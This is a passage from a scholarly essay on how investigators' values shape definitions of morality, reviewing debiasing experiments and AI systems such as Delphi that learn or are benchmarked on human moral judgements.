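Hogan's chapter is a fair test of his remedy, since he wrote it with the remedy in mind. He treats ethics as a prototype concept, meaning that some cases are more central than others, as a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. To find the central cases, he asks what people contrast ethics with, and his answer is self-interest.

Hogan has to qualify this because he thinks everything people do serves their own well-being in some broad sense. For example, a woman who relieves a stranger's pain because it distresses her also relieves her own distress. He calls self-interest egocentric when it does not depend on how other people fare. He defines a judgement, together with the action that goes with it, as more prototypically ethical the more it opposes egocentric self-interest.

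The definition is explicit, and under it Hogan can count even devotion to the Fascist state as ethical. It also covers lovers who defy racial segregation, lovers who separate to obey it, and soldiers who kill strangers for their country.

Obedience from fear of punishment falls outside the definition, because a man who helps his neighbour in order to escape torment after death is looking after himself. The exclusion therefore doesn't depend on Hogan's remark that fellow feeling is more praiseworthy. It could still change an investigator's results considerably. If members of Community A avoid the six harmless acts only because they expect divine punishment, an investigator who followed Hogan would class their restraint as prudence. Readers who did not know the definition might then underestimate how much of life the members of A regard as a matter of right and wrong.

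Hogan relies more on the definition later in the chapter. He sorts moral outlooks partly by scope, meaning whether they consider the well-being of the family, the nation, humanity or all sentient beings. He openly prefers a very broad scope and argues for it mainly from the definition. He reasons that since ethics opposes egocentric interests, its most typical object is the group furthest removed from them. Nations are further removed than families, and humanity further than nations.

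This argument draws a conclusion about what is morally best from a premise about what is most clearly moral as opposed to non-moral. One of Hogan's own illustrations of prototypes shows why that inference is doubtful. People regard lettuce as a highly typical diet food because it contrasts so sharply with fattening food, but it doesn't follow that a dieter should choose lettuce over lentils.

The definition also does not clearly favour concern for all of humanity. Hogan writes that a judgement is most prototypically ethical when it goes completely against a person's egocentric well-being, as when that person sacrifices her life. By that measure, a Fascist who dies for the state ranks above a universalist who gives ten pounds to a foreign charity. The definition supports universal concern only if one considers who benefits and ignores how much the person gives up.

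Hogan similarly argues that ethics should concentrate on preventing undeserved pain rather than undeserved pleasure. The wish to relieve pain usually comes from empathy, so it is highly typical of ethics as he defines it. Disapproval of other people's pleasures often comes from envy, jealousy or disgust, and he gives the example of his own annoyance when literary theorists win praise for muddled work. He uses the definition again in *Emotion and Empathy* (2022), the chapter where he turns to normative ethics. According to its summary, his emphasis on empathy there derives from the basic definition of ethics.

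Hogan is open about this. He writes in a note that he will mostly stress empathic concern for others because of his own ethical preferences. He sets aside moralities of deference to authority partly because of these preferences but mainly, he says, because he thinks people's spontaneous moral responses don't really depend on an authority. In another note, he explains that he includes his normative views in a descriptive chapter because he is himself an example of what he describes, and because the normative half of the book will not return to these topics. He also calls his argument about pleasure and pain "not even close to a definitive argument". These labels help a reader find and reject the steps that lead from the definition to Hogan's moral conclusions. Myrdal hoped for this when he wrote that explicit premises help readers to criticise an author.

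Hogan could also defend the steps themselves. He thinks people can argue rationally about ethics if they start from shared presuppositions, and many people presuppose that ethics restrains selfishness. He finds versions of this idea in Durkheim, Haidt, Confucius and the Golden Rule. His definition could then serve as a shared premise in a moral argument, though not as a neutral fact that settles it. But a nationalist can agree that ethics restrains selfishness and still deny that it requires equal concern for foreigners, so accepting the premise does not commit someone to Hogan's conclusion.

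Hogan uses the definition for normative purposes, but this does not show that he chose it for them. He warned about moral preferences influencing description, whereas here he argues from a description to a moral conclusion. However, the two can reinforce each other. A scholar whose definition supports her moral views would lose that support by revising it, so she may look less hard for counterexamples. Hogan might have avoided this by writing "non-egocentric" wherever he relied on the definition and keeping "ethical" for his moral conclusions. Had he written "Concern for humanity is more non-egocentric than concern for one's nation," he would clearly have needed to explain why that makes it better.

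### Whether awareness reduces bias

Nagel doubted that disclosure could do all that Myrdal wanted. He called the recommendation "salutary" but thought it "verges on being a counsel of perfection", because people are unaware of many of their assumptions and may never notice the decisive ones, even when they try hard. Myrdal was more hopeful, believing that stating one's premises openly takes the emotion out of research. Neither man supported his view with an experiment, but psychologists have since tested several ways of reducing bias.

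*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) bears most directly on Hogan's advice. It reports two experiments, one on how people assess new evidence about social issues and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. The researchers asked some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible. They led others to consider the opposite of what they believed, either by telling them to or by giving them materials that made the opposite more noticeable. In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced bias more than the request to be fair did. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* (Axt and To, 2024) suggests applying this by asking people whether they would think as well of a study if it had reached the opposite conclusion.

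"Hold the distinction in mind" sounds more like a request to be fair than a prompt to consider the opposite, but an investigator could turn it into such a prompt. Suppose she is about to report that Hogan's Jones is only talking loosely about hats, not moralising. If she feels strongly about litter, she could ask whether she would still call it loose talk if Jones had said the same words about someone who drops litter.

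Axt and To describe this strategy as widely successful, but they caution that people may settle on a midpoint between the two possibilities, or feel less certain and give a more moderate answer. Either response improves a biased judgement but would make an accurate one worse. The alternative also has to be believable. In one experiment, participants saw data that showed no link between a taste for risk and success as a firefighter. Those who had to explain two possible relationships then judged the data more accurately than those who explained only one. A follow-up found no benefit when the alternative seemed implausible. An investigator who most needs the exercise, because she finds it absurd to moralise about hats, may therefore get little help from it.

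*The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* (2024), a newer test, found a partial effect on anchoring, the tendency of a first figure to pull later estimates towards it. Participants who had seen a high figure put the likelihood that they would use the supplier again at 74 per cent on average, compared with 68 per cent among those who also considered the opposite. Considering the opposite hardly changed ratings of the supplier's service.

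Another obstacle is the bias blind spot, people's tendency to see biases more readily in others than in themselves. Emily Pronin and her colleagues, who named it in 2002, found that people still insisted their flattering self-assessments were accurate after reading how the relevant bias could have affected them. If scholars are similar, many could accept Hogan's suspicion about "almost all" of us while exempting themselves.

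Training may help with this. In *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, Siebert and Siebert (2023) cite work by Carey Morewedge and colleagues in which videos and games reduced the blind spot and several other biases. According to Axt and To, the evidence on training is mixed. Weather forecasters, for example, predict rain very well but are more overconfident than students about general knowledge. Professional philosophers were as susceptible as anyone else to the order in which they read moral cases.

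Training seems to require plenty of practice, a clear measure of success and feedback on each attempt. Weather forecasters have all three. A psychologist who classifies criticism of a flag-burner as a moral judgement lacks the feedback, because no later event will show her that she was wrong.

People tend to keep an opinion even after learning that the information behind it was false. In an experiment with 251 participants, Siebert and Siebert measured how far three techniques brought people back to their original opinion. Some participants wrote their own explanation for the opposite view, some received training about the bias, and others read counter-arguments that the researchers supplied. The counter-arguments had a very large effect, while the other two techniques had medium effects of about the same size. So awareness can help, at least when it comes with instruction about a specific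 bias, but in this experiment it helped less than other people's arguments.

Telling people that bias is common may even do harm. A forum post, *Saying "Everyone Is Biased" May Create Bias*, reports experiments in which some participants first read that the vast majority of people hold stereotypical preconceptions. They then described women, older people and obese people in more stereotypical terms than participants who had read no message. Perhaps the message made stereotyping seem normal. These experiments are far removed from scholarship, but they are a reason not to rely on a general warning that every investigator has preferences.

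Two other findings are more encouraging for a strict version of the remedy. Axt and To report that people search more thoroughly for relevant information when they expect to justify how they reached a decision. In one study, groups choosing someone to work in a home for young offenders considered more of the applicants' attributes, and more consistently, if they knew they would have to explain their process in a letter. An investigator who must write down her reasons for each classification is in a similar position. Axt and To also cite an experiment in which committing to hiring criteria in advance eliminated gender bias. This suggests that she should state her criterion before she sees the interviews, because if she states it afterwards, she may have chosen it for the result it gave.

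None of these experiments tested how scholars choose a definition of morality. Most could measure bias against a standard, such as a correct answer, an earlier opinion or equal treatment of two applicants. For definitions, researchers would have to use consistency as the standard and check whether an investigator applies the same criterion to convictions she shares and convictions she rejects. Committing to a criterion in advance would help her apply it consistently, but it would not remove the bias if she had chosen that criterion for its moral appeal.

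### Additions to disclosure

An investigator can depend less on self-knowledge by reporting the results of several criteria side by side, as the table of the two communities does. If readers can see the results of all three, she need not work out which criterion her values lead her to prefer. She can also tell which findings depend on the choice of criterion. "A has the larger moral domain" does, since it is true on only one of the three. "Members of both communities regard every harmful act they condemn as wrong whatever the authorities say" uses two of the criteria together and holds in both communities.

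She still has to decide which criteria to include. She can't report every one that philosophers have proposed, and someone who tried ten and published three could produce almost any impression. Myrdal's rule of relevance would give priority to criteria that the people under study, or substantial groups among them, use. By that rule, A's own word and idea of harm belong in the report. Myrdal called this a rule of economy and saw no logical reason to exclude premises from outside the culture, so the report could also include psychologists' formal tests. The main drawback of adding criteria is practical, because each requires its own questions and people tire of long interviews.

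Opponents can also design a study together. Nagel expected criticism from independent investigators with different commitments to reduce bias more than anyone's resolve to be unbiased would, and Siebert and Siebert's result with supplied counter-arguments fits this. Such collaborations can work on politically sensitive questions. Stephen Ceci and his colleagues, who had disagreed about gender bias in academic science, published a joint review of the evidence in 2023, and each side changed some of its earlier positions.

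A follower of Turiel and a follower of Shweder could agree on a list of acts, on questions about harm and authority, and on which answers would show that people condemn an act without believing that it hurts anyone. They would have to do this before the interviews so that neither could explain away an awkward answer later. They might get the same results and still disagree about whether to call acts that people condemn but consider harmless moral wrongs. That would still be progress, because readers could see that the remaining dispute was about how to use the word "moral".

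However, opponents cannot correct an assumption they share. Two American professors who disagree about purity may both assume that morality is mainly about how people treat one another, so neither would think to ask about duties to ancestors or rivers. The Mongolian students who listed respect first and extended it to rivers might have suggested such questions. A collaboration would therefore gain more from including people who live by the moralities being studied than from adding another professor.

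The most radical addition is to replace the word "moral" with narrower terms, as Berniūnas advises for research across cultures. The investigator would report how many acts each community considers harmful, how many it considers wrong whatever the authorities say, and how many its own word for "moral" covers, without calling any of these totals the extent of its morality. She would then no longer need to choose a criterion of the moral, which is the choice Hogan's argument concerns. For the same reason, people who collect moral judgements to train AI systems might prefer separate labels for harm, wrongness regardless of authority, and local usage.

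Narrower terms have their own problems. "Harmless" depended on whether the dead can be injured, and "fair" and "pure" are at least as open to dispute. Myrdal warned that authors hide valuations mainly in vague and loaded terms, and a narrow term can still be loaded. Readers may also replace the narrower term with "moral" and conclude that A is the more moral community, which sounds like praise.

Some questions also need the broad term "ethical". Hogan could not look for patterns in ethical thought across literary traditions without it, but he could divide the question by asking, for each tradition, which stories praise people who act against their own interests, which describe wrongs that no king could permit, and which make a character feel guilty. If the same stories often fell into all three groups, he would have some evidence that "ethical" names more than his own way of grouping them.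 Otherwise, he could report the three patterns separately and say which he meant by ethics.

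## AI systems built to follow human moral judgement

An investigator who counts harmful acts, authority-independent wrongs and local usage separately can publish all three totals and let readers draw their own conclusions. Someone who builds an AI system to give moral advice doesn't have that option, because the system has to answer its users. Many designers have tried to keep their own opinions out of the answers by training systems on other people's moral judgements. The best-known attempt is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021.

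### What Delphi learned from

Delphi is a language model that replies to a short description of a situation with a brief moral judgement. It replied that killing a bear is wrong, killing one to save a child is okay, and killing one to please a child is wrong. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) presented such replies as descriptive ethical judgements, meaning that Delphi predicts what people would say. They also called its training data a "moral textbook" for machines. A textbook usually teaches pupils what is right, so from the start they described the project in normative as well as descriptive terms.

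The textbook, named the Commonsense Norm Bank, holds about 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations. Most come from an earlier collection of social rules of thumb, and the rest from short moral stories, clear-cut ethical cases and offensive social media posts. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, supplied the judgements, and most of them were white, educated Americans. On examples it had not seen before, Delphi matched their labels 92.8 per cent of the time. GPT-3, a leading general-purpose language model when the project began, matched them 60.2 per cent of the time.

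The figure of 1.7 million overstates how many opinions people expressed. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* that they generated many items semi-automatically. For example, they took the rule that it is kind to protect other people's feelings, changed "kind" to "rude", and labelled the result as a statement to disagree with. This is a sensible way to train a model, but no crowdworker had considered the reversed statement.

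The designers also had to decide what counts as a moral judgement, and they chose not to set a criterion. They cited psychologists who doubt that moral rules can be coherently separated from conventions, and they included judgements of many kinds. So Delphi labelled throwing a metal ball dangerous and throwing a meatball rude. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) objected in *A Word on Machine Ethics* that much of this is not morality. Delphi labelled drinking soy milk bad if you are allergic to soy, which is a matter of health, and output "you shouldn't" for drinking coffee if you are Mormon, which presumably reflects a religious rule.

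When the designers scored Delphi's wording, they sorted its phrases into positive and negative, so "rude" and "wrong" could count as the same answer. A system that learned this way could fail to distinguish between the two towns that disapproved of the yellow suit. This does little harm to a user who only wants to avoid giving offence, but it matters more to someone wondering whether the man in yellow owes the family an apology or has done something they can never excuse. The designers chose the broad criterion for a scientific reason, and nothing suggests that they chose it for its moral appeal.

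The moral standards of Delphi's developers are easier to see in how they tested it for bias. They combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups to make 8,094 sentences, such as "poor people have the right to own property". They assumed that every group should have every right and counted any sentence Delphi rejected as evidence of bias. Delphi rejected 1.3 per cent of the sentences, most often those about poor and homeless people and people from regions in conflict.

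Most readers would accept that standard, but it doesn't measure how accurately Delphi describes people's moral opinions. If the crowdworkers looked down on homeless people, an accurate model of their opinions would reflect that. The sentences are also ambiguous. Someone who denies that North Koreans have a certain right may be insulting North Koreans or describing their government. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", disagreement fell to 0.2 per cent, which suggests that Delphi's earlier answers sometimes reflected the rights people actually have.

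The designers had included the offensive posts partly to teach Delphi to recognise prejudice. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) report in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* that users still drew racist and sexist answers from it after its release, and that the team updated the public version to prevent them. Leaving those answers online would have been a poor way to serve the project's descriptive aim, but the team corrected them by relying on a view about which of the public's opinions a machine should not repeat.

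### Whether a prediction is also a verdict

Talat and colleagues argued that Delphi was a model of normative ethics, regardless of what its designers called it. They held that a moral judgement prescribes how people ought to act, so a system that issues one for any situation is prescribing. They noted that the Delphi paper printed some answers in bold because three of its authors considered them approximately correct. One of these answers was that you shouldn't drink coffee if you are pregnant, a question on which medical opinion is divided. The authors' agreement with Delphi's answers would be irrelevant if it only predicted what crowdworkers think.

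Talat and colleagues also thought that the two aims require different data. A survey of moral opinion is better if it includes people who disagree, whereas a system that gives one verdict has to remove the disagreement, usually by taking a majority or an average. Averaging works well for some questions. In 1907 Francis Galton reported that the average guess in a contest to judge the weight of an ox was very close to the true figure. Talat and colleagues call it a category error to treat morality in the same way, since nobody can check a moral judgement against a true figure. They add that where most people are prejudiced against Roma, the average opinion will be prejudiced as well.

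The Roma example is persuasive even for someone who believes in moral facts. The guesses about the ox were useful because some people guessed too high and others too low, so their errors tended to cancel out. People who share a prejudice all err in the same direction, so surveying more of them does not correct the error.

The claim that predicting moral judgements is itself normative is too strong. "It's wrong" leaves out whose opinion it is, just as "The dance was lewd" does, but a designer could restore the attribution by having the system reply that about four in five American crowdworkers would call the act wrong. Even someone who approves of the act could accept that reply. Talat and colleagues make a stronger case about how people use such systems. A woman who asks whether she may lie to her sister probably wants advice, and she may take even a carefully attributed poll result as advice.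 Delphi's website carried a warning against using its answers that way, but people could still have been seeking advice in any of its four million queries.

In their 2025 article, Jiang and colleagues still describe Delphi as a predictor of people's judgements. They say they do not necessarily endorse the judgements in the data they release, and that Delphi is not ready to be an authority on anyone's daily decisions. They also argue that their method reduces the influence of designers' values. Collecting many people's judgements of familiar situations, they say, leaves designers less to decide than programming a machine with moral principles, which requires choosing which principles to consider at all. They concede that some value-laden choices were inevitable.

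Jiang and colleagues use the work of the philosopher John Rawls as a model for the project. In 1951 Rawls proposed looking for patterns in many people's judgements of particular cases. He later added that principles of justice should also correct those judgements, and this back-and-forth became known as reflective equilibrium. Jiang and colleagues say Delphi carries out only the first half, and they have since built two systems that add part of the second.

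For the first, Delphi+, the designers took 78,131 queries from the public website, many of them about gender, race or other identities, and paid crowdworkers to correct the answers. Disagreement with the human-rights sentences fell from 1.3 to 0.7 per cent. Crowdworkers still supplied the judgements, but the designers had chosen the questions to move the answers in a particular direction. Weber's historian uses her values to choose a subject when she studies abortion rather than fishponds, whereas the designers also used theirs to decide how the answers should change.

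The second system combines Delphi's predictions with ten moral rules from Bernard Gert, including "do not kill" and "do not cause pain". It breaks a situation into parts, collects a judgement of each part from Delphi and from the rules, and searches for the overall verdict that leaves the fewest contradictions. Its accuracy rose by 3.7 per cent on extreme cases, such as committing genocide to create jobs, and fell by 2 per cent on the original data. The designers thought this trade-off was worthwhile. They were probably right, but that conclusion depends on the moral judgement that an occasional mistake about genocide is worse than more frequent mistakes about manners.

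When a system like Delphi is used to control something, its answers guide decisions rather than describe Americans' moral judgements, so it matters a great deal whose morality the system has learned. Jiang and colleagues used Delphi to choose the most morally positive sentences for computer-written stories, and other researchers used it to steer software agents away from harmful actions in text-based games.

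Fraser and colleagues investigated this by giving Delphi standard moral questionnaires. It ranked personal autonomy above religion and community, and care and fairness above loyalty, authority and purity, much as younger Americans tend to. The profile is only approximate, because Delphi agreed with every statement in one part of a questionnaire and the researchers had to compare how consistently it rejected mild opposites of those statements, such as "Sometimes I can be ashamed of my country's history". Even so, people in Bhubaneswar would have reason to object if this system edited their stories.

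Like Delphi, other systems have moved from describing moral judgements to making them. Vida, Simon and Lauscher (2023), in *Values, Ethics, Morals?*, surveyed 92 papers on morality in language technology and found that 61 did not define their terms. They list eleven papers, including those on Delphi, that appeal to descriptive or applied ethics but present models that pass judgement on new situations. Vida and colleagues object that such judgements rest on empirical data without any normative justification.

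### Asking about facts and asking about rules

A designer might hope to avoid moral questions by collecting only facts. Suppose a landlord bans dogs that are large, badly groomed or aggressive. People could label photographs of dogs for those three features, and a computer could apply the ban. Nobody would have to judge whether a dog breaks the rule, since that seems to follow from the labels.

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether it does. They wrote four rules of this kind: the one for dogs, a dress code, a policy on school meals and guidelines for online comments. Each rule listed three features, and a photograph or comment broke the rule if it had any of them. They collected 2,000 of these items for each rule. For each item, twenty people who did not know about the rule said whether each feature was present. Twenty others read the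 rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer. In all, more than 3,300 people in the United States and Canada took part.

Answers from people who judged the features implied more violations than answers from people who judged the rule. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. A 20-point gap would occur if, for example, 12 of 20 people called a dog large, badly groomed or aggressive, but only 8 of 20 said that it broke the landlord's rule. If the majority decided, the dog would have to leave under the first method but could stay under the second.

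People who didn't know about the rule were more likely to report 11 of the 12 individual features, so answering three separate questions, which gives someone three chances to say yes, could explain only part of the gap. The researchers also told another group what the labels were for, for instance that the clothes were for an office or school. This group's answers still differed from those of people who judged the rule, so missing context doesn't fully explain the gap either.

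The gap carried over to AI models. Balagopalan and colleagues trained some models on the feature labels and others on the direct judgements, then tested both against direct judgements of new items. Models trained on the feature labels were less accurate and wrongly reported more violations. The loss of accuracy was about the same as from corrupting 20 to 40 per cent of the labels, or from discarding 50 to 95 per cent of the training data.

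The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could hurt someone. Wrongly calling a medium-sized dog large does little harm, but wrongly saying that its owner must give it up does more. Nagel's experimenter faced a similar decision about how much evidence to require before calling a medicine toxic. The researchers did not measure people's reasons, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

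"Normative" has a narrower meaning here than in normative ethics. A participant can say that a dog breaks the rule while thinking the rule absurd, and a record of twenty such answers is still a description of what twenty people said, so the experiment doesn't show that descriptive and normative ethics are inseparable. It does show that a description of how people see the facts is a poor substitute for a description of how they judge, so a designer who wants a machine to reproduce human judgements has to collect those judgements directly.

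Data on how lenient people are can't settle how lenient a designer should make the machine. Balagopalan and colleagues treat the direct judgements as arguably the correct ones and the feature-based models as too harsh, but a tenant who is afraid of dogs might say that the judges were too lenient.

### "Likely" and "should"

People ask general-purpose chatbots both descriptive and normative questions, sometimes about the same case. An employer may ask which of two applicants other firms would probably hire, and then which one to hire. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark that tests whether language models treat these questions differently. It contains 697 pairs of people with identical qualifications but different demographic profiles, in settings such as hiring, housing and criminal justice. In each pair, one person belongs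 to a historically privileged group and the other to a marginalised one. The researchers ask a model who is likely to be selected, or to get the better outcome, and separately who should.

They then calculate how often the model treats the two people equally in answer to each question. Their main score is the rate of equal treatment for "should" minus the rate for "likely". A model scores high if it predicts discrimination but recommends equal treatment. Among six models released in 2025 and 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged +0.55 and Claude Opus 4.6 +0.52. GPT-5.5 averaged -0.14 because it often predicted equal treatment as well as recommending it, and in some settings predicted it more often.

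Some of these differences come from the wording. In hiring and housing, the "should" question required the model to select one person, so a model could give an equal answer only by refusing. Without that instruction, GPT-5.5's average rose to +0.02. Removing a single word such as "should" or "likely" from a simplified version of the questions shifted a model's average by as much as 0.46. When the models had to choose between two equally qualified people, all six favoured whoever was listed first. An investigator who used only one order could have mistaken this for racial prejudice.

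Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge that equal treatment is a contested ideal, since supporters of affirmative action may think that a marginalised candidate should win a tie. They say that their score remains meaningful on either view. That seems too generous, as three imaginary models show:

| Answer to "likely" | Answer to "should" | Equal treatment, "should" minus "likely" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
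| Always the privileged person | Always both equally | 1 - 0 | +1 |
| Always both equally | Always both equally | 1 - 1 | 0 |
| Always the privileged person | Always the marginalised person | 0 - 0 | 0 |

The third model distinguishes prediction from recommendation in every case, yet it scores no better than the second, which never does. The score measures separation only for models that share the benchmark's ideal of equal treatment. Like the mixed claims about well-being, the claim that a model separates the two questions well depends on a value judgement in the definition. The researchers separately report which person each model favours, so a reader with a different ideal can partly correct for this.

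The score also does not measure whether the predictions are true. In education, for instance, when Claude Opus 4.6 predicted a difference, it usually predicted success for the marginalised student, but the benchmark does not check this against admissions records. The question "Who is likely to be selected?" is about what people do, whereas descriptive ethics studies what they think they ought to do. A manager may discriminate while sincerely believing in equal treatment. A third question, about whom most people would say the firm should hire, would show whether a model can distinguish what people do from what they think is right.

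### What evaluations of moral reasoning measure

Most tests of moral competence in language models address something close to that third question. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 and concluded that evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgements of selected scenarios. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this leaves out half of moral reasoning. They separate two problems. The value problem is to predict how a particular population would answer a moral question. The norm problem is to answer it according to a particular moral theory and give a justification that follows from the theory's principles and the relevant facts.

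A model can solve the value problem without solving the norm problem, or the reverse. Suppose 70 per cent of a population would let a doctor lie to a dying patient. A model that predicts this figure has solved the value problem, even if it cannot produce a reason for either answer. A model that produces a faultless Kantian argument that the doctor must not lie has solved the norm problem for Kantian ethics, even though most of the population would reject its conclusion.

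Kierans and colleagues complain that researchers often test for the first ability and claim to have found the second. Many rely on Moral Foundations Theory, the psychological theory behind Haidt's wider list of moral concerns. A questionnaire based on it may show that a model gives weight to harm. But utilitarians, Kantians and virtue ethicists all care about harm and still often disagree about what to do, so this result doesn't show whether the model can work out what any of them would conclude.

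The complaint is fair, but the proposed remedy is less normative than it sounds. Experts would write down the principles of each major theory so that researchers could check whether a model applies them correctly. Someone could use such a test without taking a moral stand, just as an examiner can mark a student's utilitarian argument without being a utilitarian. The test would show whether a model's answer follows from the theory, not whether the theory is true. Designers who wanted a system to act on its conclusions would still have to choose a theory or decide how to combine several.

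In *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, LaCroix and Luccioni (2022) think that no benchmark can measure whether an AI system is ethical. They criticise researchers who treat moral dilemmas as exam questions with correct answers. In the trolley problem, someone can save five people from a runaway trolley by diverting it towards one. Philosophers invented the problem largely to find out why people judge similar cases differently. LaCroix and Luccioni recommend talking about values instead of ethics, because people then naturally ask whose values they are.

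Their advice would improve many papers' titles. A benchmark can measure agreement with American crowdworkers or consistency with Kant, and either may be useful, but its name should make clear which it measures. Even after changing the word, though, a designer who learns that her system follows the values of educated Americans still has to decide whether it should, a decision that the word "ethics" had obscured.

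### Inferring values from a broken diet

Instead of asking people for moral judgements, designers could have a system infer what people value from their choices. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that this method cannot work without further assumptions, so it is less neutral than it might seem.

Their argument begins with the fact that people make mistakes. Someone's behaviour depends on both what she wants and how well she pursues it, but an observer sees only the behaviour. For example, a woman might announce that she is giving up sugar, then eat a slice of cake at midnight. At least four accounts fit what she did. The numbers below show how much she values each option.

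| Account | Eating the cake | Leaving it | How she chooses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the option she values more | Eats it |
| Anti-rational | -1 | 0 | Takes the option she values less | Eats it |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Eats any cake in front of her, out of habit | Eats it |
| Tempted | 1 | 2 | Counts immediate pleasure three times over | Eats it |

On the first account, she wanted the cake and her announcement didn't reflect what she wanted. On the second, she did the opposite of what she wanted. On the third, she had no preference. Most people would choose the fourth, that she wanted to keep to her diet but gave in.

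More observations don't settle which account is right. If she throws away a box of biscuits the next morning, we can add to the first account that she enjoys throwing away biscuits, and to the second that she hates it. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any behaviour is compatible with any set of values, given a suitable account of how the person chooses. The anti-rational account is the easiest to construct. We start with any explanation of someone's behaviour and reverse all her values and her way of choosing. The two reversals cancel out, so the new explanation predicts the same behaviour as the old one.

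When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would express an account. Once a program contains a full record of the woman's behaviour, the rational account needs only one more short instruction, namely that she values whatever she does. The other two odd accounts are about as short. The temptation account has to specify both what she really wants and how temptation distorts her choices, so it will probably be longer. A preference for simplicity would therefore tend to favour the wrong accounts.

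The accounts lead to the same prediction about what she will do tomorrow, but to different ways of helping her. A household assistant acting on the first would order more cake, and one acting on the fourth would keep cake out of the house. A designer who prefers the fourth has to assume, roughly, that what people say about their diets when calm, or regret the next morning, is better evidence of their values than what they do at midnight.

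Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. Like Frankena's recommendation of a definition, they need not be moral. Most are so ordinary that friends make them about each other without noticing, but some are contestable. A friend who thinks dieting is a cruel social pressure may believe that the woman truly wants the midnight slice and made the announcement to conform. A designer who shares that opinion could build it into the assistant, and the behavioural data would never contradict it.

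The result concerns only inference from behaviour. Evidence about the brain might narrow the possibilities, but someone would still have to decide which brain process counts as valuing. The result also doesn't affect a system that only predicts what people will say or do, since all four accounts make the same predictions. Delphi, for example, could match crowdworkers' labels without any theory of what the crowdworkers deeply cared about. The difficulty arises when designers claim that a system serves people's values.

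### Whose views, how measured, how combined

Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risks, argued in *Social choice ethics in artificial intelligence* (2020) that society has no single overall moral view for an AI system to find. Even designers who give up on hidden values and only want the system to follow society's stated moral views must first make three decisions, which he calls standing, measurement and aggregation.

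Standing is about whose views count. Delphi was based largely on the views of American crowdworkers, and this affected its answers. For example, it classed eating with your left hand in India or Sri Lanka as normal, although many people there consider it unclean. Adding labels from Indians and Sri Lankans would help with that question but raise others, such as whether their opinions should affect the advice an American receives about divorce. A poll can't settle whose views count, because someone has to decide whom to poll.

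Measurement means finding out what those people think, and the result can depend heavily on the method. Balagopalan and colleagues found that people who looked at the same dogs gave different answers to two questions that seemed equivalent. Talat and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants resolved moral dilemmas differently when they read them and when they acted them out in virtual reality. It is not obvious which version reveals what people really think. A designer may have moral reasons for preferring the judgements people make while reading calmly or those they make under pressure.

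Aggregation is the problem of combining conflicting views. Suppose 100 people rate an act from -3, gravely wrong, to +3, admirable. Sixty rate it -1 and forty rate it +3. By majority the act is wrong, but its average rating is +0.6, on the good side. If the designers instead forbid only what a large minority considers gravely wrong, the act is permitted, since nobody rated it -3. Because the same ratings lead to different verdicts under different rules, someone has to decide whether strong feelings should count for more than mild ones and how much protection a minority deserves. Both are old questions in political philosophy.

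Baum insists that designers can't leave the three decisions to the AI, because it needs the answers before it can start to learn from anyone. But designers may decide for reasons other than their moral preferences. Delphi's makers assembled their data mostly from existing collections, which drew on English-language websites and American crowdworkers because they were convenient. American opinion could become Delphi's default without anyone believing that Americans have better morals than Sri Lankans. Delphi's history is therefore stronger evidence for Hogan's conclusion that unexamined choices shape the result than for his suspicion about what drives those choices.

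### Why designers still need descriptive data

Baum points out that designers who ignore public opinion and program an AI system with their own ethical theory still have to decide who counts, for example whether to include future generations or the AI itself. They would be making the same kind of choice as designers who consult the public, but with less information about whom it might offend.

Moral principles are also hard to apply without examples. "Do not lie" and "do not hurt the people you love" both sound right, but they conflict when the truth would hurt a relative. Jiang and colleagues argue that people's judgements of many such cases contain information about exceptions that nobody has managed to write down as rules. A designer can use that information and still knowingly overrule the judgements she finds prejudiced.

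Other people can also check descriptive data. Fraser and colleagues could compare Delphi's answers with what psychologists know about young Americans, and Talat and colleagues could point to the soy milk, because the project had published its sources and examples. If the designers had relied on their own sense of right and wrong, critics would have had much less to examine.

The data are most useful when designers keep the disagreement in them. Kierans and colleagues describe newer benchmarks that test whether a model reproduces the range of opinion in a population rather than a single answer. A system that learned this range could tell a user that most of the Americans surveyed would condemn an act and most of the Mongolians would not. The user could then make up her own mind, as a reader of the investigator's table could.

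A system that acts can't always leave the decision to someone else. The program that screens dogs for the landlord has to admit or refuse each dog. Balagopalan and colleagues recommend that developers disclose the questions they asked the labellers and say which uses the labels suit, a version of Hogan's advice to be explicit. The landlord could go further and publish the share of people who thought a given dog broke the rule, the threshold for refusing it, and his reason for choosing that threshold. A survey can establish the share, but a tenant who thinks the threshold unfair would have to argue with the landlord about it.
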